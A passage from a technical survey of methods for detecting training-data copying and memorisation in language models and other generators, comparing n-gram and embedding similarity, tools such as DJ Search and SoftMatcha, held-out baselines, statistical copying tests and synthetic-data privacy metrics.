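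A small table in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) shows that specialised embedding models can also rate opposite statements as more similar than equivalent ones. A model for medical text gave "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour" a similarity of 0.96, but gave "Stage II cancer" and "Stage 2 cancer", which mean the same thing, 0.92.

Embeddings do respond to negation, but comparing a reversed sentence with a paraphrase can hide this, because a reversal usually changes one word and a paraphrase changes many. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026), reversed sentences shared about 72% of their distinct tokens with the original, while full restatements shared about 6%, and the reversal moved the embedding less than the restatement in all 180 cases. When the edits were equally large, the reversal moved it more in 29 of 36 comparisons.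 *ALEE* (2026), a test with small edits in many languages, found that negation was the easiest change for embedding models to detect, ahead of antonyms and of swapping who did what to whom, although no model detected every change.

An example in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) fits this explanation. It starts with a long sentence saying that funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98.

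A copying test can reasonably give a negated sentence a high score, since a generator that adds "not" to a training sentence has still copied the rest. Faithful rewording is a bigger problem because it lowers the score. *Focus On Facts* measured both effects with a small embedding model before any special training. Near-copies with altered facts had an average similarity of 0.9919 to the original, while rewrites that kept the facts but changed the style averaged 0.8269. With a cut-off of 0.95, that model would flag the typical near-copy, which n-gram search could have found anyway, but miss the typical paraphrase.

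*Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) reports that training an embedding model to notice such fine differences makes it worse at general search. So a tester may do better to find candidate pairs with an ordinary embedding model and then compare their numbers, names and wording.

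## What each measure catches and misses

The two searches give each output an n-gram score and an embedding score. Each score can be high or low compared with the scores of human text from outside the corpus, so there are four combinations.

| | High embedding similarity | Low embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|
| High n-gram overlap | A copy of a whole sentence or passage, perhaps with small edits | A stock phrase, or a copied fragment inside a text about something else |
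| Low n-gram overlap | A paraphrase, or a different text on the same topic or in the same format | New text, a translation, or text stitched together from many sources |

An output that scores high on both measures is easy to classify. Every other combination of high and low scores includes both copied and harmless text, so a tester has to read the output alongside its nearest training text to know which it is.

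The table compares an output with one training text at a time, so text stitched together from several sources, such as the earlier sentence joined from three, falls in the same cell as new text. A translation also falls in that cell if the embedding model handles only one language, but a multilingual model may place it close to its source. Both measures can also miss a program that copies what another program does without copying its wording.

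### One source and five outputs

Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "The council voted on Monday to close the old library ." It has 11 tokens, counting the full stop, and 9 trigrams. Here are five possible outputs compared with it, ignoring capitalization.

| Output | Shared trigrams | Trigram cosine | Longest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council voted on Monday not to close the old library . | 7 | 0.74 | 6 tokens |
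| The council voted on Monday to raise parking charges . | 4 | 0.47 | 6 tokens |
| The council decided on Monday to shut the ageing library . | 1 | 0.11 | 3 tokens |
| On Monday councillors decided the ageing library would shut . | 0 | 0 | 2 tokens |
| Volunteers will run a new library in the next village . | 0 | 0 | 1 token |

Inserting "not" before "to close" reverses the meaning but breaks only two of the source's nine trigrams. The new sentence has ten trigrams, so the score is 7/√(9 × 10) = 0.74. That score is right for a copying test, but it would mislead a tester checking whether the two sentences agree.

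The sentence about parking charges reports different news from the source and shares only the opening that local papers use for such reports. Its longest match is six tokens, the same as for the sentence with "not". The trigram cosine separates the two sentences here, but it would be low for a longer text even if that text contained a distinctive copied fragment.

The third and fourth outputs keep the source's meaning. The third changes three words in place, which lowers its cosine to 0.11, less than one ScratchGAN sample scored for sharing "I didn't know how to" with its neighbours. The fourth also changes the word order and scores zero, as does the fifth, which has nothing to do with the council's vote. A tester with only n-gram scores would report both as new. An embedding search should find the source of the fourth, but it can also return that source for the fifth, because the source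 and the fifth output are both about local libraries.

### Paraphrases and ideas in GPT-2

In *Do Language Models Plagiarize?*, Lee, Le and colleagues (2023) tried to count these cases separately. They distinguished verbatim plagiarism (exact copies), paraphrase plagiarism (synonyms, changed word order or translation into another language and back) and idea plagiarism (restating the core of a text at a different length, for example as a summary). They tested GPT-2 because it was the latest model with a public replica of its training corpus, and used 10,000 unprompted texts for each of twelve combinations of model size and sampling method.

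Their detector works in four steps:

1. Use the whole output as a search query and retrieve ten training documents with BM25, a standard ranking formula that rewards shared words, especially rare ones, and ignores their order.
2. Split the output and each document into sentences and find pairs with many words in common.
3. Join neighbouring pairs into longer passages and discard short ones. A verbatim match needs a shared string of at least 256 characters, and other matches need at least 150 characters on each side.
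4. For suspected paraphrases, require at least one pair of sentences that a trained classifier accepts as a paraphrase and that mention exactly the same named entities, such as people and dates.

The fourth step added checks to correct the detector's labels. The team had started with an improved version of the winner of a 2014 plagiarism-detection contest and checked 200 of its results by hand. Only 51% of its paraphrase labels were correct. It labelled near-duplicates that differed by one character as paraphrases, and it missed differences in numbers and dates. With the extra checks, 88% of the paraphrase labels and 62% of the idea labels were correct.

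The team then fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on three collections of specialised text and used the detector to compare its outputs with both the web corpus and the new data. These are the shares of outputs with each kind of match under top-k sampling.

| Model | Corpus searched | Verbatim | Paraphrase | Idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Web text | 0.65% | 0.32% | 0.38% |
| Fine-tuned on patent claims | Web text | 0% | 1.71% | 1.61% |
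| Fine-tuned on patent claims | Patent claims | 0% | 0.02% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on COVID-19 articles | Web text | 0% | 0.79% | 1.22% |
| Fine-tuned on COVID-19 articles | COVID-19 articles | 0.46% | 5.48% | 4.85% |

A third model, fine-tuned on abstracts of scientific papers, produced almost no matches of any kind. The detector marked 548 of the COVID-19 model's 10,000 outputs as paraphrases, while a search for verbatim matches alone would have reported 46.

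Lee and colleagues describe their rates as a lower bound because the detector misses many cases. On two labelled test sets, it found 72% and 79% of the paraphrases but only 41% and 30% of the borrowed ideas. Wrong labels raise the rates, but probably not enough to offset the missed cases. For example, if 62 of every 100 passages labelled as borrowed ideas are real cases, and the detector finds 30% to 41% of all real cases, there are about 150 to 210 in total. The detector's first two steps also rely on shared words, so it would struggle with the sentence about councillors deciding that the ageing library would shut.

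It is harder to tell whether these matches are copying. In one published example of paraphrase, the COVID-19 model generated a statement that cardiovascular disease, diabetes and hypertension raise the risk of severe illness. The training text makes the same point in other words, but so did much of the medical literature at the time. A researcher who wrote about COVID-19 without copying would probably trigger the detector too. The example of idea plagiarism is a patent claim about choosing advertisements based on a user's behaviour, which describes targeted advertising in general.

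The patent model's output also matched the web corpus far more often than it matched the patents the model had just trained on. The team attributes this to a resemblance between patent claims and GPT-2's original corpus, since the claims are the most predictable of the three collections for GPT-2. They retrained the model without the 30% of claims that were most predictable for GPT-2, and the paraphrase rate against web text fell from 2.18% to 1.58%. In a similar experiment, they removed 11,120 COVID-19 articles that closely resembled others. Paraphrases of the fine-tuning data fell from 6.02% to 4.06% of outputs, while verbatim matches stayed at 11 in 5,000. Repeated text is easier to memorise, which would explain the drop in paraphrases. But an output is also more likely to resemble an article by accident when many articles in the corpus make the same points.

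### Fewer exact copies, more similar outputs

*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* tried to stop Pythia-2.8B from repeating its training text, and the two measures moved in opposite directions. The method compares the probability the model gives each token of a training passage with the probability from a model that has had less exposure to the passage, such as an early checkpoint. Where the gap is large, the model is probably reciting. The method identifies the pattern of internal activations at those places and pushes the activations away from it whenever it appears during generation.

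| Strength of the push | Exact reproduction | Similar but not exact | Shared 4-grams | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 30.7% | 81.1% | 0.913 |
| 1 | 24.8% | 35.6% | 54.5% | 0.785 |
| 5 | 10.7% | 25.9% | 36.5% | 0.641 |
| 30 | 4.6% | 19.8% | 25.6% | 0.545 |

"Similar but not exact" again means an embedding cosine above 0.8. This group grew at strength 1, but exact and similar outputs together fell from 84.2% to 60.4% of the total, so the model moved away from the originals overall. At strength 30, similar outputs outnumbered exact ones by about four to one, so counting only exact matches would make the problem look nearly solved.

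The increase also depends on how an approximate copy is defined. In a separate test with a looser threshold, approximate copies fell from 42.2% to 34.1%, while exact copies fell from 46.1% to 8.9%.

Cosine similarity cannot tell leakage from legitimate similarity, so showing that training on a passage caused the resemblance would take a test that varies the model's exposure to the passage. In one published pair of outputs, before the push, the model continues a notice about a forum that has moved with instructions for opening "a new account (if necessary) here". Afterwards, it leaves out the words in brackets, keeps the thirteen words before them, and ends with a request to check the FAQ. An exact-match test no longer counts this as a copy of the notice, though most readers would. The new ending is standard wording on Internet forums, so the model may have copied that part from somewhere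 else.

### DJ Search

Some methods try to cover the ground between exact search and sentence embeddings by looking for a particular run of words while tolerating changes in it. DJ Search is the program with which Lu and colleagues computed their originality scores for novels, poems and speeches. For each run of at least five words in the output, it does the following:

1. Look for the run word for word with the Infini-gram index.
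2. If there is no exact match, use BM25 to pick the web documents that most resemble the output.
3. Compare the run with every run of five words or more in those documents, and accept any that is close enough in meaning.
4. After a match, make the run one word longer and try again. After a failure, drop its first word.

The third step uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent single words. For each word in one run, the program finds the most similar word in the other run, then averages these similarities. It does the same in the other direction and keeps the lower average. It leaves out common function words such as "the" and "on". This takes less computation than sentence embeddings, because the program can calculate the similarity of every pair of words in the vocabulary once and reuse the results, whereas each run would need a new sentence embedding. The work for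 a single run still grows with the square of the document's length, so the program compares each run with only a few documents.

The published threshold for DJ Search is 0.95. The paper defines a match as a distance below the threshold, which at 0.95 would accept almost any two runs, so the figure is presumably a similarity. A similarity threshold that high makes the search strict. In the library example, "to close the old library" and "the ageing library would shut" share the word "library" and have two pairs of synonyms, close/shut and old/ageing. For the three pairs to average 0.95, the synonym pairs would need an average similarity of 0.925, so DJ Search would probably reject this paraphrase. In a run with five content words, one word can change if its substitute has a similarity of at least 0.75 to the original.

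The comparison also ignores word order, so "the library sued the council" is a perfect match for "the council sued the library". It may miss negation too, because many lists of function words include "not".

The shortcut in the fourth step is safe only for exact matches. If a run of words does not occur in the corpus, a longer run that starts with it cannot occur either, so the program can move on. But an average similarity can rise as the run gets longer. For example, if four of five content words match exactly and the fifth has a similarity of 0.72, the average is 4.72/5 = 0.944, and the program rejects the run. One more exact match would raise the average to 5.72/6 = 0.953, which passes. DJ Search can therefore miss some of the reworded passages it is meant to find.

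Counting reworded matches as well as exact ones widened the gap between human and model text considerably. In novel writing, the human writers' originality score was 52.2% higher than the models' with exact matches alone and 102.5% higher with both kinds. For runs of eleven words or more, the share of unmatched words was 3.7 percentage points higher in human text than in text from OLMo Instruct under exact matching, and 16.3 points higher when reworded matches also counted. Much of what looked new in the model's longer phrases under exact matching was therefore close to something on the web.

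Fine-tuning on human preferences gave the opposite pattern. It lowered the models' scores by 30% when only exact matches counted, but by 8.9% when reworded matches also counted. Lu and colleagues suggest that models pick up certain turns of phrase that people prefer. If so, a change of style would appear in an exact search as a large increase in copying, even though the fine-tuned models' text was only slightly closer in content to existing web pages.

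They also found that covering half of a machine-written passage with matches took 13.4 web documents on average, against 41.2 for a human-written one. This count is useful to a tester because matches from a few documents are more suspicious than the same amount of overlap spread over hundreds.

### SoftMatcha and SoftMatcha 2

Deguchi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *SoftMatcha*, describe a faster way to allow for synonyms. Their program compares embeddings only within the vocabulary and never across the corpus itself. In advance, it stores a list of the positions of every word in the corpus. Given a phrase, it then:

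1. Finds all the vocabulary words whose embeddings are close enough to each word of the phrase.
2. Merges the position lists of the words in each group.
3. Keeps the places where a word from the first group comes directly before a word from the second, and so on.

SoftMatcha took 0.098 seconds to search 3.4 billion words of English Wikipedia, compared with 0.005 for exact matching and 0.389 for an embedding search that used eight graphics processors. For "homemade bombs", exact matching found 107 matches and SoftMatcha found 1,473, including "home-made grenades". The top results of the embedding search included articles on a nuclear bomb and a civil-defence booklet called *Survival Under Atomic Attack*. These articles are on the right topic, but the embedding search cannot show where the phrase appears or guarantee that it returns every text containing it.

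SoftMatcha cannot match a passage in which a word has been added or dropped, and it would need about 20 TB of memory for a trillion tokens. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) replaces the position lists with a suffix array, the sorted index that Infini-gram also uses. A suffix array can look up only one exact phrase at a time, and a ten-word phrase with a few synonyms for each word has too many variants to try. SoftMatcha 2 therefore builds the variants from left to right and drops each one as soon as it stops occurring in the corpus. For "close the old library", it would start with words like "close" and "shut", extend each with words like "the", and continue only with the pairs found in the corpus. With this and two related shortcuts, each extra word in the query multiplies the number of lookups by 2.3 on average instead of 5.2, which reduces the lookups for a ten-word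 query more than a thousandfold.

If c₁, …, cₘ are the cosine similarities between the words of the query and the words that replace them, the score of a match is

1 − log_β( Σᵢ (β^(1−cᵢ) − 1) + 1 ), with β = 10,000

The score is a little below the lowest of the word similarities, so one bad substitute is enough to make a match score low. In the paper's example, "bronze" replaces "gold" with a similarity of 0.63 and "medals" replaces "medal" with 0.85, and the score is 0.62. A plain average would give 0.74. For an added or missing word, the program multiplies the score by a penalty that lowers it slightly for common words such as "of" and more for informative ones.

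This measure suits outputs that replace words without reordering them, such as the sentence in which the council "decided" to "shut" the "ageing" library. It misses outputs that change the word order, such as the version that begins with "On Monday councillors". Yoneda and colleagues also note that it can't match a phrase to a single word, such as "United States" to "U.S."

Embedding tests can also match opposite statements, because words with opposite meanings appear in similar contexts and so have similar embeddings. A search for the German phrase for "I love books, but" returned "I hate books" with a score of 0.54, above the usual cut-off of 0.45. A French search for "I eat meat" returned a phrase about not eating meat, with a score of 0.70. This does little harm in a copying test, but anyone using the tool to find texts that make the same claim would have to check every result.

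The index covers FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. It took 53.8 hours to build and takes up 21.6 TB, including the text. On a server with 128 virtual processors and a terabyte of memory, half of the searches finished within 90 milliseconds and 95% within 278. For exact lookups, 95% finished within 0.34 milliseconds, about 33 times faster than Infini-gram. The index handles queries of at most 12 tokens because longer windows need more storage.

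A tester can get around this limit by cutting each output into overlapping windows. Yoneda and colleagues did this to check for contamination in 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks, the test sets developers use to compare models. They flagged a question as contaminated if at least 80% of its ten-token windows had a match in FineWeb-Edu with a score of 0.6 or more. Exact matching alone flagged 338 questions, and allowing substitutions added 36. The team read those 36 and judged that 29 were really contaminated. In 11 of the 29, only details such as the numbers differed. For example, one puzzle was about two numbers with a sum of 25, and the corpus contained the same puzzle with a sum of 139, followed by its solution. Some of the other 18 differed only by an extra comma, and a tester might have found those with exact search by standardising punctuation first.

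So the substitutions raised the count by roughly a tenth, whereas Barbero and colleagues estimated that string matching undercounts copies in model outputs tenfold. The two experiments differ in almost every way, including how loosely they define a copy, and neither gives a general correction factor. A search that swaps single words will also miss freer paraphrases. In a paraphrase-detection test, SoftMatcha 2 scored 84.3 and exact matching 65.5, but BM25, which ignores word order and does not match synonyms, reached 82.8.

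Time is the main obstacle to using SoftMatcha 2 on every output. A 256-token output has 247 ten-token windows, which would take about 22 seconds to search at 90 milliseconds each. Searching 10,000 outputs one after another would take around 61 hours, and probably longer, because most of the queries the team timed had five tokens or fewer. It makes sense to run the exact search on everything first, as DJ Search does, and to try substitutions only on the windows left unmatched.

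## Comparing with text the model never saw

The searches described so far score each output, for example by longest match or cosine similarity. That score means little until the tester runs held-out text through the same search, in pieces of the same length as the outputs. Barbero and colleagues had no such baseline for their cosine cut-off of 0.95, so we can't tell how many unseen maths problems would also have passed it.

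### Comparing the upper tails

Suppose that a generator's outputs have an average cosine similarity of 0.60 to their nearest training texts, and that 20 outputs in 10,000 are exact copies. The copies raise the average by 0.0008, which is too little to notice. But they all lie at the top of the distribution, so the tester should compare the upper tails of the scores for the outputs and the held-out texts. If one held-out text in a thousand scores above 0.90, about 10 of the 10,000 outputs should score that high without copying. With the copies, about 30 would.

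*Beyond the Stitching Assumption* (2026), which tests generators of records that combine table entries with text, sets its cut-off from held-out records in this way. One generator that reuses pieces of real records had many outputs within the cut-off. Another had 1.0% of its outputs within a cut-off set at the 1% level, the rate expected of held-out records, yet about ten outputs were practically identical to training records. The study therefore calls for inspecting such records individually, whatever the overall rate. *Categorical Prior Lock-in* (2026) likewise reports a near-duplicate rate alongside its average distance.

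The same approach works for n-grams. *StoryScope* (2026) checked 50,672 machine-written stories for text from the corresponding human stories. It counted a shared 13-gram only if it went beyond the overlap found in shuffled human controls, and 352 stories (0.70%) had one. The rate ranged from 0.43% for Kimi K2.5 to 1.17% for Gemini 3 Flash. Only 73 stories met a stricter rule for near-verbatim overlap, which required a shared run of at least 30 tokens, among other conditions.

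### A test with three samples

*A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta, 2020) turned the comparison with held-out data into a statistical test. The test uses the training set, n held-out items and m model outputs.

1. Find the distance from each held-out item and each output to its nearest training item. For text, this could be 1 minus the cosine similarity.
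2. Compare every output with every held-out item, and let U be the number of pairs in which the output is farther from the training set.
3. Divide U by mn. The result estimates the probability that a random output is farther from the training set than a random held-out item.

The test estimates the probability that a generated sentence is farther from its nearest training sentence than a held-out sentence is from its own. If the generator has learned to write like the source of its training data, this probability is ½. A lower value suggests copying. For example, if three held-out sentences have distances of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50 and three outputs have distances of 0.10, 0.35 and 0.45, the output is farther in 3 of the 9 pairs, or 33%.

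To judge whether a difference from ½ could be chance, the test converts U to a standard score:

Z = (U − mn/2) / √(mn(m + n + 1)/12)

If there is no copying and each sample has more than about 20 items, Z approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value below −5 would occur about three times in ten million. A large positive value means the outputs are farther from the training data than real text is, usually because the generator is poor.

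This test detects a general drift towards the training data well but can miss a few copies. Suppose we compare 1,000 held-out texts with 1,000 outputs, of which ten are exact copies and the rest behave like held-out text. The probability that a random output is farther from the training data than a random held-out text falls only from 0.5 to 0.495. This gives a Z of −0.39, which could easily occur by chance. With samples of equal size, it would take about 60,000 of each to bring Z down to −3. Looking only at the texts closest to the corpus reveals the copying with far fewer samples. If the ten closest of all 2,000 texts are outputs, the chance of this happening without copying is about one in a thousand.

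### Testing each region separately

A generator can also copy in one region of the data and write badly in another, so that the two effects cancel. Meehan and colleagues therefore divide the training data into cells of similar items with a clustering algorithm, compute Z within each cell, and average the results:

C = Σ P(cell) Z(cell) / Σ P(cell)

Here P(cell) is the share of held-out items in the cell, and the sums leave out cells with too few outputs. For text, the cells would roughly correspond to topics.

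The team first tried the method on a generator whose copying they could control. The generator places a small cloud of noise around every training point, so it approaches pure copying as the clouds shrink. On a simple two-dimensional dataset, C was near 0 at the best setting and fell sharply as the clouds shrank, while three common measures for comparing generated data with real data hardly changed. On images of handwritten digits, C wrongly indicated slight copying at the best setting, so a small negative score is weak evidence of copying.

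The scores for individual cells are often more useful than the average. In one digit generator, one cell scored −8.54 and another +3.30. If these were the only two cells and had equal weight, C would be −2.62, which hides how strongly the generator copied in the first cell. But small cells need a lot of held-out data. For a large image generator, there were only 50 held-out images per category, which limited the test to three cells.

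Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Data-Copying in Generative Models*, constructed a generator that copies but passes the test. It returns a training point 40% of the time and a point from a poor imitation of the data the rest of the time. Suppose, for example, that a poor output is farther from the training set than a held-out item in five cases out of six. A copy is never farther, so the overall probability is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5, the same as for a generator whose outputs are distributed like the held-out items. Dividing the data into cells does not help, because copies and poor outputs lie in the same cells.

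Bhattacharjee and colleagues define copying around each training point instead. An output copies training point x if it lies in a ball B centred on x such that

q(B) ≥ λ p(B) and p(B) ≤ γ

where q(B) is the probability that an output falls in the ball, p(B) is the same probability for fresh real data, and the tester chooses λ and γ. Suppose λ is 20 and γ is one in 10,000. If fresh human sentences land in a ball around a training sentence once in a million times and the model's outputs land there once in 10,000 times, the ratio is 100, so those outputs are copies. The share of copied outputs for the constructed generator is then 40%, as it should be.

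This is a better definition, but it is hard to apply to text. Of a million held-out sentences, only one on average would fall inside the ball in this example. The researchers get around this by measuring a larger ball and scaling the result down, which assumes that the data thin out around each point in a regular way. They prove that without some assumption of this kind, the amount of data needed can be arbitrarily large. The assumption is doubtful for text, where the same licence can recur word for word in thousands of documents. The definition also misses copies that a generator has transformed, such as images with a colour filter, and would presumably miss a translated paragraph too.

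### The share of outputs closer to the training data

Companies that publish artificial versions of private tables, such as medical records, also need to detect copies. Platzer and Reutterer (2021), in *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data*, proposed splitting the real records at random into two equal halves and training the generator on only one. The tester finds the nearest real record in each half for every artificial record, then computes the share of artificial records that are closer to the training half, splitting ties equally. A share near 50% means the artificial records are not systematically closer to the training half.

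On four public datasets, six of the seven generators they tested scored between 49.5% and 52.4%. The seventh, synthpop, scored 58–60%, so its records were systematically too close to the training data. The researchers also made fake synthetic records by copying training records and replacing some of the values with values from other records. On census data, these copies scored 94.3% with 10% of the values replaced, 59.2% with half replaced, and 50.3% with 80% replaced. Synthpop scored 58.0% on the same data, so two very different processes can score about the same. One of the six generators that passed was a product of MOSTLY AI, where Platzer worked.

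With this measure, poor outputs do not cancel out copies. A poor output is about equally far from both halves, so it has about a 50% chance of being closer to the training half, while a copy is always closer to it. The generator that copies 40% of the time would score 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%. Rare copying is still hard to detect, because 1% of copies would raise the share only to 50.5%, and with 10,000 independent outputs the standard error is half a percentage point.

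The two sets of real data must also be the same size, which is a serious obstacle for text. When they differ, the expected share for a generator that copies nothing is not 50% but, as *Creation begins with understanding* (2026) states,

training size / (training size + held-out size)

With 300,000 training sentences, as for ScratchGAN, and 10,000 held-out ones, the benchmark is 96.8%. A generator that copied every sentence would score 100%, only 3.2 points higher. *XGenBoost* (2026) draws training subsets of the same size as the held-out set and averages the results over many draws. This restores the 50% benchmark but hides most of the copying. The source of a copied sentence has a 1 in 30 chance of being in the subset. When it isn't, the output's nearest neighbour is equally likely to come from either set, so a generator that copied everything would score about 1/30 + 29/30 × 0.5 = 51.7%.

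The share is therefore useful only if the developer set aside as much text as the model trained on, which nobody does for a large language model. For a finished model, it is better to search the whole training corpus with both the outputs and the held-out text, and compare the two sets of scores. The outputs and the held-out text can both be much smaller than the corpus.

### What a closeness test misses

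Steier, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics*, write that a share of 50% or less means the artificial data give an attacker no information about who was in the training set. Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, found strong evidence against trusting closeness tests this far, although they tested several related measures and not the share itself. The main one compares the 5th percentile of the artificial records' distances to the training data with the same percentile for held-out records, so it reflects the closest cases and not the average.

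The team tested three older kinds of generator on three datasets. In seven of the nine combinations, every artificial dataset passed. The team then ran membership inference attacks, which compare the output of generators trained with and without a given record to work out whether it was in the training set. Attack scores range from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (always right). For one combination in which every dataset had passed, the team attacked all 1,000 training records and scored at least 0.6 on 200 and at least 0.8 on 54.

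One record in a census dataset shows how this happens. It was the only one that gave the person's native country as "Holland-Netherlands". Of the generators trained on it, 92% produced records with that value, while the others never did. Anyone who saw the value in the output could conclude that this person was in the training data. The artificial records with that value were not especially close to the person's record in other respects, so the distance measure showed nothing unusual.

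In the terms used here, that generator memorised something without copying a record. A text generator could do the same by reproducing one rare surname from its training data in an otherwise new paragraph. A closeness test would correctly classify the paragraph as not a copy, but that result would not show that the model had not memorised the name.

van den Burg and Williams measured this gap between closeness and memorisation for their generator of face images. For each training image, they divided the distance to the nearest held-out image by the distance to the nearest generated image. A ratio above 1 means that the generator produced something closer to the training image than any held-out image was, which suggests memorisation. Across the training images, this ratio did not correlate strongly with their memorisation score.

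They give three reasons. The ratio depends on which images are in the two samples, so it is noisy for any single image. It also needs a distance measure that matches how people judge similarity, but theirs compared pixels. Finally, the two scores measure different things, since a generator can depend heavily on one image without producing anything close to it in a limited sample. They conclude that nearest-neighbour tests may detect memorisation across a whole model but are unreliable for single items.

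Comparing a model's average performance on training and held-out data can also miss memorisation. On handwritten digits, van den Burg and Williams trained a generator slowly enough that its training and test losses showed no gap. Yet the log-probability the model assigned to one digit was about −97 when that digit was in the training data and about −178 when it was not. So a small gap between ScratchGAN's perplexity on training and validation sentences would not have ruled out memorisation of individual sentences.

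Measures that average over the data are especially likely to miss such cases. Wang, Cardenas and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Generative Models on Tabular Transportation Data*, therefore compare training and held-out taxi trips at a low percentile of the distance to the nearest artificial trip, because usually only a small part of the training data is at risk. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) points out the opposite error. Where real records naturally cluster, a small distance looks like a leak even if no single record had any influence. Held-out data correct for this because held-out records from the same cluster have small distances too.

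Publishing the scores can leak training data. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, recovered 78–100% of the outliers in the training data using only a generator's output and the results of its privacy tests. Testers working with private text should therefore be careful about releasing nearest-neighbour scores or offering them as a service.

### When the held-out text was in the corpus

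The baseline fails if the model was trained on the supposedly unseen text. Merrill and colleagues found this when they measured the novelty of text from Pythia 12B, an open model trained on the 334 billion tokens of the Pile. They first used the Pile's validation set as the human baseline, as McCoy and colleagues had used held-out documents for RAVEN. They took 500 documents, cut each to its first 1,000 tokens, and looked for matches in the training set.

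Of these documents, 2.4% appeared in the training set in full, 13.6% shared a run of at least 100 tokens with it, and 25.0% shared a run of at least 50. The model's text looked more original than these human-written documents at every n-gram length.

The team confirmed the contamination by estimating how long a chance match could be. They assumed that at least 90% of tokens carry 1.8 bits of information or more, and concluded that almost no run of 23 or more tokens in new text should appear in the Pile. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. A run of 23 tokens carries about 23 × 0.9 × 1.8 = 37 bits, so there are about 165 billion plausible versions of it, roughly half the number of tokens in the Pile. At 30 tokens, there are over a thousand times as many versions as tokens in the Pile, so a chance match is very unlikely.

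As a cleaner baseline, the team used Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was collected. To calculate the average match length in the table, they found the longest run of tokens ending at each token that also occurs in the Pile, then averaged the lengths over all tokens.

| Text | Average match length | Longest match |
|---|---|---|
| Pile validation set | 29.94 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
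| Reddit posts and papers written later | 4.74 tokens | 66 tokens |
| Pythia 12B, no prompt | 6.19 tokens | 376 tokens |

Against the later text, the result reversed, and only 93% of Pythia's 10-grams were new, compared with 98% of the human ones. But for runs of four tokens or fewer, Pythia's text was slightly more novel, with 8% of its bigrams new, compared with 5% of the human ones.

Contamination distorts the baseline most in the upper tail, where a copying test relies on it most. Twelve of the 500 validation documents were complete matches, so no output of the same length could have a longer match. These documents also raise the overall average match length. Each has an average of about 500 tokens, so together they account for about 12 of the 29.94 tokens.

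Even with the contamination removed, the comparison is not entirely fair, because the later baseline had only Reddit posts and scientific papers. Many of the long runs that Pythia copied were licences and standard computer code, which are much rarer in those sources. One was a 64-token run from a licence that occurs 45,000 times in the Pile. Some of the gap between Pythia and the human writers therefore probably comes from the kind of text rather than a greater tendency to copy. A baseline with the same mix of code and prose would show how much.

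### The matched comparison

Cooper and colleagues argue that reproducing a training passage is evidence of memorisation only if the model is more likely to produce it than comparable text it never saw. They call the unseen passages controls, and require them to match the training passages in source, format, length and anything else that could affect the score. They also require the same model, prompts and scoring for both sets.

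Two of their examples show why the controls are necessary. When they told OLMo 2 32B Instruct to repeat a passage, it reproduced training and non-training passages equally often, so its success was not evidence of memorisation. They also tried a published method that searches for a short prompt to make a model produce a chosen sentence. It worked on Llama 2 13B with a famous line by hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also with a statement that basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

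To decide how high a score must be, they use a conformal test, which ranks the passage being tested among the controls. With N controls, the p-value of passage s is

p(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

Suppose 4 of 999 controls score at least as high as the passage. Then p = (1 + 4)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. If the passage were another unseen text of the same kind, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it would rank this high at most 0.5% of the time.

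The smallest possible p-value is 1/(N + 1), so showing a false-positive rate below 0.1% requires more than 999 controls, however extreme the score. A control with the same score as the passage adds to the numerator, which raises the p-value and weakens the claim.

The formula explains the false-positive rates in their Wikipedia experiment, which used 5,000 training passages and 5,000 newer ones as controls. The score was whether the model continued a passage word for word. The false-positive rate of 1.84% for 10-token continuations follows if the model did this for 91 controls, since (1 + 91)/5,001 = 1.84%. The rate for training passages was 7.54%, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation would also appear in unseen text.

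For 50-token continuations, the floor is 0.04%, compared with 0.74% for training passages. The floor comes from the one contaminated control, (1 + 1)/5,001. Contamination makes the test too cautious here, because a control that the model has memorised raises the threshold for every other passage.

Cooper and colleagues used the exact probability of each continuation as a finer score than reproduction rate, and set the cut-off so that about 0.1% of unseen passages would pass. After they subtracted the false positives, 2.64% of the 50-token continuations counted as memorised, compared with 1.06% of the 10-token ones. Judged by reproduction rates alone, the 10-token continuations would have shown ten times as much memorisation as the 50-token ones.

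For whole books, they used a later book by the same author as the control. The control for *The Hunger Games* was *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", a poem the model had certainly seen many times. They removed such quotations before taking the highest score in the control as the cut-off. Some books can have no good control. For example, there can be no new Sherlock Holmes story by Arthur Conan Doyle, because he is dead. In such cases they recommend comparing with other unseen mysteries or with general prose, and reporting that choice.

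The guarantee covers each passage separately. A tester who checks 10,000 unseen passages and flags every one with a p-value of 0.005 or less should expect about 50 false alarms.

### Using similarity as the score

The formula works with any score, so a tester can replace the probability of generating a passage with the similarity between an output and its nearest training text. The outputs then replace the passages being tested, and held-out human texts are the controls. If 4 of 999 held-out texts are at least as close to the corpus as an output is, the output again gets p = 0.005.

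In the original test, a low p-value supports the claim that the model memorised a particular training passage, because the only intended difference between the two groups is that the model trained on one of them. When the test uses similarity instead, a low p-value shows only that the output is closer to the corpus than human text of this kind usually is. The 0.5% false-positive rate also no longer holds, because it depends on an uncopied output being just like another control, and now a model wrote the output while people wrote the controls.

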